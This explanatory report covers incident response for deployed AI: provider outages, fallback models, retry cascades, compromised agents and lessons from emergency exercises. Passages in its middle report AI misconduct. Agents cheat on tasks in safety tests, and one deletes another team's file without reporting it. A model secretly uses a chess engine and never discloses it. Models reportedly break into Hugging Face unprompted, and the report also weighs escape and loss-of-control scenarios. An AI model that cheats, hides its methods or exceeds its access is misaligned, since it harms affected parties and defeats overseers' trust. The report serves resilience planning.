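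ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, with no confirmed common cause. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the companies gave different explanations. OpenAI reported a routing error and Anthropic an "infrastructure issue". Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". A model provider that rents machines from a rival could fail whenever the rival does.

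| Date (UTC) | Where the fault was | Duration | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | AWS, northern Virginia | 14.5 hours in total | None named by AWS |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare | About 3 hours for most traffic, 5.5 hours to full recovery | Websites of ChatGPT, Sora and Claude |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 34 minutes for OpenAI's routing error; about 3.5 hours for some Grok services; Claude recovered by 16:16 | ChatGPT, Codex, Claude and Grok |

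Cloudflare failed again on 5 December 2025, according to its *Code Orange* (2025). The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications that use its network.

A second provider is much less useful if even a small part of its downtime has the same cause as the first provider's. If two providers are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, both are down together for 53 minutes a year, but if a tenth of each one's downtime has a shared cause, they are down together for more than nine hours.

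Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) quotes advice to use more than one company for DNS, the system that directs traffic to a website, and to keep checking for dependence on a single vendor. A one-time check will miss dependence that arises later, when a supplier changes its own suppliers.

### Ranking services and choosing a fallback

For each service, the deployer should estimate the cost of an hour without it, how long customers can wait, and whether people could do the work instead. At the travel company, the sales assistant would rank above the refund agent because losing it costs $900 an hour in bookings, compared with $300 an hour for manual work when the refund agent is down. Restoring a tool that drafts newsletters can wait a week. A help line for stranded passengers should never depend on a model alone.

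The table compares four fallbacks. Its entries are mostly judgement.

| Fallback | Cost | Delay | Quality | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Low charges for use, plus upkeep of a second set of instructions and tests | Seconds if already connected, days or weeks if not | Often similar, but instructions written for one model may suit another badly | Different filters and different misbehaviour |
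| Self-hosted open-weight model | High if servers stand idle | Minutes if running, perhaps hours if not | Usually lower than the best closed models | The deployer must supply its own filters and monitoring |
| Reduced service, such as search and prepared answers | Low after the initial work | Seconds | Does much less, but predictably | The agent loses its power to act |
| Manual work | Staff time | Minutes to hours, depending on who is on duty | Good for hard cases, slow for large numbers | People can question odd requests, but tire and make mistakes |

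The charges for a second provider are easy to estimate. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent run that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 would cost 30 cents, so testing the fallback with 300 runs a month would cost about $1,080 a year. A server running an open-weight model continuously would cost about $175,000 a year, at an assumed $20 an hour.

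Outage.Report recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the 12 months to early September 2026, with about 22.5 hours of downtime. If the travel company's sales assistant were down for that long, the company would lose about $20,000, at $900 an hour. Avoiding that loss would pay for the tests and some engineering work, but not for an idle server. The count comes from complaints by ChatGPT users, so a company that uses an API should use its own records instead.

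Renting a server only when needed would be far cheaper, but the AWS outage shows that the deployer may be unable to start the server when it needs it. A self-hosted model makes more sense for a service that must keep its data in-house or for a company that already runs suitable machines.

Another option is to buy the same model from a different seller. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as well as its own API. Switching sellers keeps the model's behaviour the same and protects the deployer when one seller's servers fail, but it doesn't help if the model itself is at fault. Futurum Group also reports that enterprise access was off until an administrator enabled it. Before an outage, the deployer has to enable access and get legal approval to send customer data to the new seller.

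### Whether one provider's outage overloads another

When a large provider fails, its customers may all turn to the same alternative. If one provider has three times the traffic of another and a tenth of that traffic moves to the smaller provider, the smaller provider's load rises by 30%. A fallback that worked in every test could then be slow or unavailable when the deployer needs it.

None of the outages examined here is confirmed to have happened because customers left a failed provider and overloaded another. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's routing error and SpaceXAI's failure in Memphis each had its own cause. Anthropic's explanation, an "infrastructure issue", is too vague to rule out overload, but it doesn't mention customers arriving from other providers. Anthropic's API returned "overloaded" errors to many users on 25 November 2025. IsDown's *Outage in Claude AI* (2025) suggests heavy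 traffic as the likely cause but doesn't link it to a failure at another provider.

There is better evidence that a company's own returning customers can cause overload. As Cloudflare recovered on 18 November, a backlog of login attempts, made larger by retries, overwhelmed its control panel for another 50 minutes. So a deployer can reasonably plan for overload at its second provider without assuming that it will happen. It could pay for reserved capacity, or move only its highest-ranked services and run reduced versions of the others.

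### A different model misbehaves differently

Switching models changes the risk of misbehaviour as well as the quality of the answers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method, which tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

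The table uses Gray Swan's published results for two models released in November 2026. The misuse tests measure how often a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Expected in 1,000 runs or attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | 0.8% | 8.0% | 8 and 80 |
| Help with chemical weapons | 1.4% | 5.7% | 14 and 57 |
| Help with biological weapons | 2.9% | 6.2% | 29 and 62 |

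Suppose a deployer has 1,000 agent runs a day, normally on GPT-6.2 Astra, with Gemini 4 Neon as the fallback. At these rates, it would expect 8 runs with cheating in a full day on Astra and 80 in a full day on Neon. If an outage moved only 100 of the runs to Neon, the expected total would be about 15, with 7 from Astra and 8 from Neon, which is roughly double the number on a normal day. If each case took ten minutes to check, checking a full day's cases would take more than 13 hours for Neon, compared with 80 minutes for Astra. Switching from Neon to Astra would lower the risk.

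These rates were measured in tests, not in ordinary use. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and a model could average 8.0% by cheating every time in two of the 25 and never in the rest. A deployer whose work resembles those two scenarios would then see constant cheating, while others might see none.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess test would measure its own ability. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answers. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", Astra used the engine in none of five runs. This small test covered only one task, but it suggests that a deployer can reduce some misbehaviour by stating its rules more clearly to both models.

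Measured rates can also be too low. UK AISI treats its figures for cheating, which come from other tasks, as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

Self-hosted models can misbehave too. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test. Two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

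A cautious deployer would give a fallback model fewer permissions than the usual model until the fallback has passed tests on the deployer's own tasks. For example, the travel company's second model could answer questions about refunds while staff handle the payments.

### How timeouts and retries spread a failure

A provider's failure can also take down parts of a deployer's system that don't use AI. Suppose a website sends ten requests a second to a model that normally answers in two seconds, so about 20 requests are open at once. If the model stops answering and the website waits 60 seconds before timing out, the number of open requests climbs towards 600. A server that can hold only 100 fills up in about eight seconds, and then every page on that server stops loading.

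Retries add to the load. If three layers of software each try a failing request up to four times, one customer's question can turn into 64 attempts.

*Compound AI System Reliability* includes ten timeout cascades and nine cases of endless retries or deadlocks among its 150 incidents. In eight of the cascades, a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. One of the nine retry or deadlock cases ran up $2,400 in API charges over a weekend because the software didn't increase the delay between retries and had no rule to stop retrying after that type of error. Another five incidents began when the system reached its rate limit.

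The usual remedies are short timeouts, a limited number of retries with increasing delays, and a circuit breaker. In the study's tests, the breaker opened after five failures in 30 seconds and returned a prepared answer instead of waiting. This reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. Giving each component its own memory and connection pools cut the share of simultaneous requests affected from 78% to 28%.

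The breaker has to check the content of answers, because most AI failures in such systems come with a normal success code. The study's quality checks added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request, a delay that a chat service could probably accept more easily than a voice service.

These proportions may not hold for deployers in general, because the 97 incidents from open-source projects came mostly from users of two software frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the 53 company incidents came from only a few organisations. The researchers also tested the remedies on only one system, which had six components and was not in live use. Systems with at least three remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with basic monitoring alone. The researchers did not compare the systems that had these remedies with systems that used delayed retries, which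 many companies already use.

If a provider fails while an agent is making a payment, the fallback model may repeat the payment, much as the agents in Lia and Dipta's tests did after an unclear error. To prevent this, the deployer can give each payment a unique reference and have the payment system reject duplicates, whichever model sends them.

### Testing the switch

CoSAI recommends drills that check recovery procedures and measure response times. A deployer can also always send about 1% of its ordinary requests to the fallback, so that it quickly finds out when a key has expired or an update has broken the connection.

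Rare faults take many test runs to detect. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n independent runs, the deployer can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious mistakes on those tasks is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, 300 clean runs rule out rates above about 1%, and 1,000 rule out rates above about 0.3%. Repeating one easy task 300 times doesn't show how often the agent fails at its other tasks.

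During an AWS outage in 2025, the company's support site switched to another region as planned, but a system that held account data then gave wrong responses, and the site blocked legitimate customers. AWS had designed a way to bypass that system if it didn't respond, but not if it responded wrongly. A deployer should therefore test how its switch handles a provider that returns bad answers, as well as one that returns nothing.

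Automatic switching can make an outage worse. Later in the AWS outage, health checks alternated between passing and failing, and the automatic system removed working capacity until engineers disabled it. Cloudflare's network also recovered and failed repeatedly, because good and bad versions of the file alternated. A deployer that returned to its provider at each recovery would have failed again within minutes. As a precaution, a deployer can wait for 30 minutes of correct answers before returning, move its least important service back first, and let the duty manager override the automatic switch. The 30 minutes is a guess that each company should adjust to its own record of outages.

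### What to ask suppliers to promise

The contract's notice terms should specify whom the provider will contact, how quickly and by what route. They should also require the notice to state which models and regions are affected, when the next update will come, and whether answers may have been wrong or data exposed. The deployer needs that last item to tell an outage from a more serious incident. *SoK* lists unclear responsibility between vendors and operators, along with delayed diagnosis, as a cause of weak responses, so the contract should also specify who preserves logs and for how long.

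AWS commits to publishing a summary after a major failure, covering the scope, contributing factors and planned changes, and to keeping it available for at least five years. This is only a partial model, because the summary comes after the event is closed. It can help deployers prepare for the next outage but can't help them during the current one.

A deployer should also ask for notice before a provider changes or retires a model, and for the names of the main suppliers the service depends on. Small customers may not be able to negotiate any of this, but they can still subscribe to the provider's status page, keep running their own test requests, and choose a second provider partly by how much it discloses.

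A deployer also needs a way to reach its provider when the provider's website is down, such as a phone number or address where it can report a stolen key.

### When the deployer is compromised as well

Suppose the travel company's model provider goes down at 10:00. At 10:10 the security investigator finds that someone is using the refund agent's account to send money to unfamiliar cards. Staff following the outage playbook would move both agents to the second provider. The playbook for stolen accounts calls for canceling the agent's keys in the first provider's control panel, which isn't responding.

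Moving the refund agent to the second provider could leave it compromised, because only the model would change. The agent would keep its stored instructions, documents and access to the refund system, any of which the intruder may control. If p is the chance that the agent is still compromised, moving it costs an expected p × $4,000 an hour in false refunds, using the figure from the earlier example. Manual work costs $300 an hour, so the move is worthwhile only if p is below 7.5%. After the investigator's discovery, p is much higher than that.

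The company should suspend the refund agent's account in its own refund system, which it can do without the provider, and process refunds by hand. The sales assistant can move to the second provider once staff have checked that it shares no accounts or stored data with the refund agent. It should use a new key, kept somewhere the intruder has not reached. The area commander should approve each move while both incidents are open.

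The outage may hide signs of the intrusion. A burst of failed logins often indicates an attack, but during the Cloudflare failure, customers of its access-control service saw widespread login failures, so such a burst would have been weak evidence of one. Cloudflare still recorded successful logins correctly, so those records were a better place to look for an intruder.

Cloud accounts can be unreachable too. For about an hour and a half at the start of the AWS outage, many customers had trouble signing in to the control panel. A customer whose key had been stolen might not have been able to cancel it there that night, while any server the thief controlled would have kept running. A deployer can prepare by setting up an emergency way to block its agents' access that doesn't depend on the model provider or the deployer's usual cloud login. It can also keep its own records of prompts, outputs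 and actions in case the provider's logs are unavailable.

An outage can also give responders time, because an agent can't act without its model. The pause doesn't stop an intruder who is using the account directly, and it ends without warning when the provider recovers. Queued jobs will then run, including any the intruder added, and stolen keys to the model will work again. Before the provider recovers, staff should freeze the queue and block the refund agent at the company's gateway, the server that passes its requests to the model. They should reconnect the agent only after replacing its credentials and checking its stored instructions, and start with a low limit on refunds.

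## What exercises have shown

Many of the rules for handling simultaneous AI failures, such as freezing rebuilds or ranking one engineer's tasks, are proposals that nobody has tried in a real incident. A company can try them with its own staff in an exercise.

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their response to an invented incident while a facilitator gives them new information, called injects. In a functional exercise, they perform their actual duties, such as writing plans and briefing managers, in a simulated emergency. A full-scale exercise also sends crews and equipment into the field. Most AI exercises have been tabletops about a single failure, whereas electricity companies have rehearsed combined attacks for years.

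### The US government's AI exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, responding to a simulated cyber incident in an AI-enabled system. They came from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services.

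The players worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate a response. Some told reporters that an attack on an AI-enabled system needs a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

Dividing the four-hour exercise equally among 50 people would have given each less than five minutes to speak. That may be long enough to find out who would call whom, but it can't show whether an engineer could revoke a stolen key while another team was restoring a server.

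Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, hosted another exercise in San Francisco later that year, with more than 90 experts. This time the participants tested a draft of CISA's planned playbook. They included critical infrastructure companies that were adding AI to their operations.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* offers its scenarios for others to use. One aim of the exercises was to examine how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident". Such an incident is harder to handle than a single alert because responders have to follow a chain of linked steps, but it doesn't force them to choose between two unrelated emergencies.

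CISA said that lessons from both exercises would go into what became the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook's overview does not list the changes, so an outsider can't tell which of the players' difficulties led to a new instruction. Even so, having people try out a draft they will later have to use is a better check than asking them to comment on it.

The playbook also supplies NIST's working definition of an attack on AI. Exercises based on it will tend to cover intrusions and leave out cases where a model misbehaves without an attacker.

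### Exercises for governments and developers

More recent exercises have focused on how a national government would respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises with a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and they recommend a response to an acute crisis involving advanced AI.

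Participants prioritized three capabilities: rapid analysis of AI and cyber events, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Their wish for a plan is only weak evidence for planning in advance, because people who have just improvised through a session will naturally want one, and the exercise did not test whether a plan would have helped.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three tabletop exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with UK AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

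Less than two weeks after that report appeared on 1 July 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. The European scenario was still realistic, because criminals were misusing models too, but officials who had rehearsed only that scenario would have looked for a criminal behind the break-in.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that came closer to simulating simultaneous failures. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. They later also had to consider signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that the developer had created artificial general intelligence. Much of the difficulty was deciding how the clues fitted together, as it was for OpenAI's staff in the summer of 2026.

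Developers run their own exercises but disclose little about them. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

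The planning Curi describes is mainly political. The executives expect a public backlash and want to influence the laws that would follow, so they are focusing on educating members of Congress. This may be sensible preparation for a company's lobbyists, but it doesn't give its engineers practice in technical response. OpenAI's other exercises may well cover that, but its statement is too general to show whether any of them simulate several failures at once.

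The executives consider whether the catastrophe could start with a swarm of agents that escapes from a test or with a person who finds a new way to misuse a public model. Curi treats these as alternatives, but a developer could learn more by rehearsing them together, since its abuse team and its model specialists would want the same logs and might both want to shut down the same service.

| Exercise | Players | Failures in the scenario | What is public |
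|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 (two) | More than 50 and more than 90 experts | A cyber incident in an AI-enabled system, with several stages | Scenarios, aims and a partial list of participants |
| Robot Insurgency | People acting as US national security officials | One acute AI crisis | A report with participants' priorities |
| RAND Europe and partners | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Large-scale misuse of one model | A report of findings |
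| Institute for Security and Technology | People from academia, think tanks and elsewhere | Possible loss of control, foreign interference and weak infrastructure | A description of the session |
| OpenAI, reported in 2026 | Company teams | "A range" of scenarios | A short statement |

Most of these players had far more authority than an incident commander. A cabinet can debate whether to shut down a model, but it won't discover that the shutdown would erase evidence another team needs. An exercise has to include the people who operate the system to reveal that kind of conflict.

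Exercises inside one company have a different weakness, because a team that practises only with its own company's logs doesn't learn to ask what another developer might know. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used tools built on DeepSeek and other Chinese models to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Claude Code where to sell it. If that account is right, Anthropic could have seen the attempted sale but not the theft.

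### What power companies learned from combined attacks

The best-developed exercises that combine failures come from the electricity industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, has run an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. For two days, hundreds of organisations rehearse their own emergency plans at the same time. Executives then hold a separate tabletop exercise.

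The GridEx VI exercise in 2021 combined cyber and physical attacks. Communications became "severely strained", and participants found that this could "essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks*. A utility might have enough repair crews for both attacks but be unable to tell them where to go.

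More than 250 organisations took part in GridEx VII in 2023. The executives again recommended ways to keep voice and data links working. They also recommended better arrangements for running the grid during long disruptions to energy markets, and better coordination between industry and federal governments. Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk* reports that the executives met again the following March and agreed on the recommendations, and that several companies had begun to carry some of them out.

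GridEx VIII took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with the executive tabletop on the 20th. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). Gas, water and telecommunications companies also took part (Kovacs, 2025). The exercise tested how the grid would withstand a coordinated attack by a hostile state (SANS Institute, 2025). In one part of the scenario, several drones attacked a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station.

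NERC released its lessons in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* summarises three recommendations:

- Military bases and power companies should agree on how much electricity supply the bases' critical facilities need and what threatens it.
- The bodies that supervise the grid in each region should improve their communication with the council that links the industry's leaders to government.
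- Governments should clarify which technology companies may legally use against drones, and what help is available.

An AI developer could use the first recommendation almost unchanged. In an outage it might want to reserve capacity for hospitals, but it can't do this well unless the hospitals have already said which of their services depend on the model.

The drone problem was a lack of authority. According to Utility Dive, power companies can watch for drones near their sites, but US airspace rules let them deal with one only once it is safely on the ground. NERC said this was often too late. A written plan with the instruction "stop the drone" can easily hide such a limit. Hugging Face had a similar problem with the models that attacked it in July 2026. An exercise helps because somebody eventually has to say how they would carry out the instruction, and under what authority.

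Communication problems appeared in all three exercises. Organisations may keep identifying the same weakness without repairing it. But the recommendations narrowed from communications in general in 2021 to links between particular bodies in 2025, so the companies may have fixed the simpler problems first. A larger and harder exercise could also reveal weaknesses that an earlier one missed. Nobody can say which explanation is right without the same test in each exercise.

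In GridEx, one attacker causes all the problems. The same is true of Cyber Storm, a national US exercise. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After Action Report* (2023) describes more than 2,000 people responding in March 2022 to a simulated coordinated cyber incident affecting critical infrastructure. Players who know that the scenario is a coordinated attack have good reason to assume that everything they see is connected. That assumption would have misled anyone dealing with the unrelated Azure and CrowdStrike failures in July 2024. An AI company should therefore also practise with two failures that look related but aren't.

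### What went wrong in 50 disaster exercises

Reports on single exercises rarely show which mistakes are common. *Twenty Challenges in Incident Planning* (Karagiannis and Synolakis, 2017) looked for patterns in 50 disaster exercises held in Greece, France and Malta between 2000 and 2015. Five were tabletops, 40 were functional exercises and five were full-scale. The scenarios included earthquakes, tsunamis, chemical releases, mass-casualty incidents and a threat to public health.

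The two researchers helped to design, run and evaluate the exercises. They used injects to see how managers planned under pressure. For example, actors posing as journalists asked how many people had been hurt, to find out whether the managers knew. After each exercise, the researchers interviewed players about what had been difficult. They recorded 160 planning problems of 20 types, about three per exercise.

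The table gives some of the most common problems. The AI equivalents are hypothetical.

| Problem | Share of exercises | What happened in one exercise | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor information from the scene | About a third | Asked for the number of victims, medics sent a description of every patient | Asked how many customers are affected, a team sends its whole log |
| Overlooking work that the response creates | More than a quarter | Managers decided on a camp for earthquake survivors but never chose a site or counted the tents | A company switches to a fallback model and nobody checks its refunds |
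| Giving a task to nobody, or to several teams | About a third | Three search teams went to a sector that needed one, and another sector got none | Two teams trace one stolen key while nobody handles the outage |
| Not checking how the steps fit together | About a third | People fleeing toxic gas reached the shelters before anyone had ordered them to open | Engineers cancel old keys before the servers have new ones |
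| Slow decisions | About a third | Officials were still deciding on a tsunami warning when the first wave arrived | A commander waits for a confirmed cause while an agent keeps acting |

All of these can happen in a single disaster. Simultaneous incidents probably make the second, third and fourth more likely, because one team may create work for another, and each team sees only its own plan.

Managers sometimes stopped planning when information was late. In one exercise, the organisers hid the safety data sheet for a leaking chemical. Players spent half an hour looking for it, although they could have found the same information elsewhere. In another, managers ordered tests on sick passengers aboard a cruise ship and postponed everything else until the results came back. By contrast, UK AISI stopped its tests in July 2026 before it knew the cause.

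They were also too optimistic about outside help. Reinforcements arrived later than planned because of traffic, breakdowns or the artificial conditions of the exercise, and managers sometimes asked for too few. A company that relies on an outside security firm could make the same mistake by assuming the firm's investigators will be available as soon as it calls.

Decisions took longer each time another organisation had to agree, even within one exercise. In a simulated chemical release, a regional official, the prefect, had the legal power to order an evacuation, but the local mayor had to advise on the details and carry out the order. The organisers had also simulated an overloaded telephone network, so nobody could reach the mayor and several decisions had to wait. Unified command between a developer and a deployer would carry the same risk, so the two companies should agree in advance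 what each may do if it can't reach the other.

The best plans came from managers who made provisional estimates when facts were missing and revised them as reports came in. Successful managers also compared several plans when they had time and settled for one or two when they did not. They either built alternatives into the plan or kept control of the overall strategy while letting field teams make more of the decisions.

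That last finding gives some support for letting incident commanders contain fast-moving incidents without waiting for an area commander, but it is not proof, because the managers who delegated may also have been more experienced.

Dividing resources among several incidents is part of what Karagiannis and Synolakis call incident support planning, which is the work of an emergency operations centre. They observed it in only 12 of the 50 exercises, so they have the least evidence about it. When staff tried to draw up a plan, their most frequent difficulty was confusion over roles and responsibilities. The responders Shultz and Son interviewed also described trouble over who was in command.

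The study gives a reason to be careful with tabletops too. It recorded 49 problems with understanding the situation, such as missing or late reports, all of them in the other 45 exercises. At that rate, the five tabletops would have produced about five. A likely reason they produced none is that a facilitator gives players their information, so nobody has to chase missing reports.

But the researchers observed only support planning in the tabletops. Support planning also produced just one such problem across the seven livelier exercises where they observed it, so the type of work may explain most of the difference. A company that has run only tabletops should still assume it hasn't tested how information reaches its commanders.

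### How strong the evidence is

Organisers write most accounts of exercises and have reasons to be positive. CISA's announcement of the June 2024 tabletop quotes 12 officials and executives, who are all favourable and don't mention any decision that went wrong. Such praise is normal in a press release, but it isn't evidence that the players performed well.

Surveys of participants have a similar weakness, because people may enjoy an exercise and make useful contacts but still handle the next emergency badly. Participants might even give lower ratings to an exercise that exposed serious failures on their part.

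Karagiannis and Synolakis recorded what players did as well as what they thought, so their findings deserve more weight. But they set out to find problems, so their results don't show how often managers succeeded. They also say their data could not establish a direct link between the problems and whether managers chose and carried out suitable objectives. Their exercises ended in 2015 and involved fire crews and evacuations, so the shares in the table are a poor guide to how often an AI company's staff would make the same mistakes.

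The effects of exercises on documents and attendance are easier to show than their effects on incident response. CISA revised a playbook after an exercise. GridEx VIII attracted 70% more small and medium-sized utilities and more Canadian participants after earlier reports had recommended increasing both. Higher attendance does not show whether those utilities would now restore power faster.

Changes that follow an exercise may have other causes. In December 2025, a month after GridEx VIII, the annual US defence law gave state and local police more power to act against drones. The timing is weak evidence that the exercise led to this change, because Congress takes months to write the law and NERC did not publish its recommendations until the following March.

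OpenAI took part in the June 2024 tabletop exercise, which practised sharing information between organisations. Two years later, its own teams failed to connect several sightings of the agents' message board. This suggests that a company shouldn't count an exercise with outside partners as practice in sharing information internally. It doesn't show that the tabletop was useless, because the tabletop covered a different problem and probably involved different people.

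These exercises were not designed to show whether practising combined failures prepares people better than practising the same failures one at a time. Lia and Dipta made a similar comparison for AI agents, and their combined tests exposed some failures that the single ones missed, but teams of people may behave quite differently.

A fair trial would randomly assign teams to single or combined practice, give both groups the same number of hours, and then test everyone on the same new combination of failures. Suppose half of the teams missed a conflict between two containment measures after single practice, and a fifth of the teams missed it after combined practice. The trial would need about 40 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more teams if the difference were smaller.

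Few AI companies have 80 response teams, but an exercise the size of GridEx could supply that many. It could give half of its participants the cyber and physical attacks on separate days and the other half both at once. Power companies that share a grid affect one another's results, so 370 organisations would count as fewer than 370 independent teams.

Until someone runs such a trial, a company can compare the cost of an exercise with what it might save. A four-hour tabletop exercise for ten people would cost $4,000, assuming $100 an hour per person. In the example of the travel company with three incidents and one engineer, putting the engineer's tasks in a better order saved $3,900, not counting the passport theft. The exercise would roughly pay for itself by preventing one mistake of that size.

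A company with 24 five-day incidents a year can expect about seven of them to start while another is open, so the exercise would have to improve the response to one of those seven to be worth its cost. Preparation could easily double the cost, and the exercise would then have to improve two. This estimate leaves out the risk that a real incident may begin while staff are occupied with the exercise. Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 fell on the first day of GridEx VIII.

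## Designing and scoring an exercise with several failures

Most published exercises rehearse one failure or one attacker, so a company that wants to practise for unrelated failures will usually have to write its own. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a manual from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives an exercise method that suits any hazard. FEMA still uses the programme and requested comments on its paperwork in June 2026 (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, Federal Register, 2026).

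Under HSEEP, planners first set priorities for the whole exercise programme. Each exercise then goes through four stages: design and development, conduct, evaluation, and improvement planning. An AI company can break these into eight steps:

1. State the decision to test.
2. Choose a combination of failures that forces somebody to make that decision.
3. Decide whether the failures share a cause.
4. Write a timed list of injects.
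5. Brief the controllers, who deliver the injects.
6. Run the exercise.
7. Score it.
8. Assign repairs, each with an owner and a deadline.

The AI examples below are invented, and the design advice is a proposal except where it names a source.

### Choosing the decision and the type of exercise

An objective such as "test our incident response" is too vague to score. Under HSEEP, objectives should be specific and have a time limit. In its example, city staff have 15 minutes to warn the public about a chemical spill. The travel company's objective could be to decide, within 15 minutes of a second incident, which of the two gets the engineer.

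The decision being tested determines which failures to combine. For example, to test whether staff reconnect an agent safely after an outage, a planner can use "outage, then misbehaviour" from the interaction matrix. Adding a theft would make the exercise harder without testing that decision any better.

A planner can give the failures a common cause to test whether players find the link, or use unrelated failures to test whether players assume a link that doesn't exist. The planner should record the true causes in what HSEEP calls a "ground truth" document, so that controllers can answer players' unexpected questions consistently.

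The type of exercise depends on what the company needs to observe.

| Type | What players do | What it can test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss an invented incident with a facilitator | Who has authority over a shared system, and whether two playbooks conflict | Doesn't show how long anything takes |
| Functional | Do their own jobs in real time, but only simulate moving people and equipment | Detection, handovers and competing requests for one engineer | Doesn't prove that the technical steps work |
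| Full-scale | Carry out the response with real people and equipment, often alongside other organisations | Whether replacing keys locks out servers during a switch to another provider | Costs the most and needs close safety supervision |

HSEEP also includes drills, which test a single task, such as cancelling a key. It recommends building up to more complex exercises over time, though not always in a fixed order. Berry, writing in Domestic Preparedness, recommends a tabletop as a cheap way to check whether an organisation has the plans and capabilities to handle several incidents at once. A company could start with drills, discuss a pair of failures in a tabletop, and then run a functional exercise.

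### The M.OR.D.OR. scenarios

*Increasing Resilience to Cascading Events* (Pescaroli, Wicks and colleagues, 2018) examines solar storms and cyberattacks, which have very different origins but can disable some of the same technology, such as satellite positioning. It therefore recommends building a scenario around a weak point that many causes could affect. The paper calls this kind of scenario M.OR.D.OR., short for "massive, overwhelming disruption of operations". For an AI company, the weak point might be the login system or the gateway to a model.

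In one pattern, the technology fails by itself. Players must keep essential services running and decide what to restore first, possibly without knowing what caused the failure. Pescaroli and colleagues warn that doubt about the cause could be enough to halt ordinary procedures. An AI version could begin with strange outputs that might come from tampering or training.

In the other, the technology fails during a familiar emergency, so responders lose their tools when they most need them. In September 2017, for example, a strong solar flare disrupted radio and GPS on one side of the Earth while emergency services were dealing with Hurricane Irma. Pescaroli and colleagues knew of no evidence that the flare had complicated relief work. At an AI developer, a model outage might also disable the assistant that responders use to read logs.

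Pescaroli and colleagues say emergency managers and infrastructure companies should try the scenarios in real exercises. The researchers report no results from such exercises and can't say how likely the scenarios are.

### How hard to make the exercise

If two failures start together, players may notice only one, and if the second starts after the first is over, the company has run two ordinary exercises. A good time to introduce the second failure is when someone is in charge of the first but the response still needs a person or system that the second will also need. Controllers can wait for players to reach that point, but should set a latest time for introducing the second failure in case players are slow.

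Exercises can skip quiet periods. *Practice as You Play* (Adams, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes two functional exercises, each three and a half hours long, in which emergency staff in Rhode Island prepared for a simulated storm. The scenario covered the 72 hours before landfall, but players received updates for only four points in that time. Skipping time works for a storm, but a company that wants to measure delays in minutes needs to run the clock at normal speed.

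A clue is usefully ambiguous if it fits two explanations and players can find evidence to tell them apart. A sudden rise in one customer's requests might come from software retrying after errors or from a thief with a stolen key. Players could find out which by reading some of the requests. Without such evidence, players can only guess, and the score will partly measure luck.

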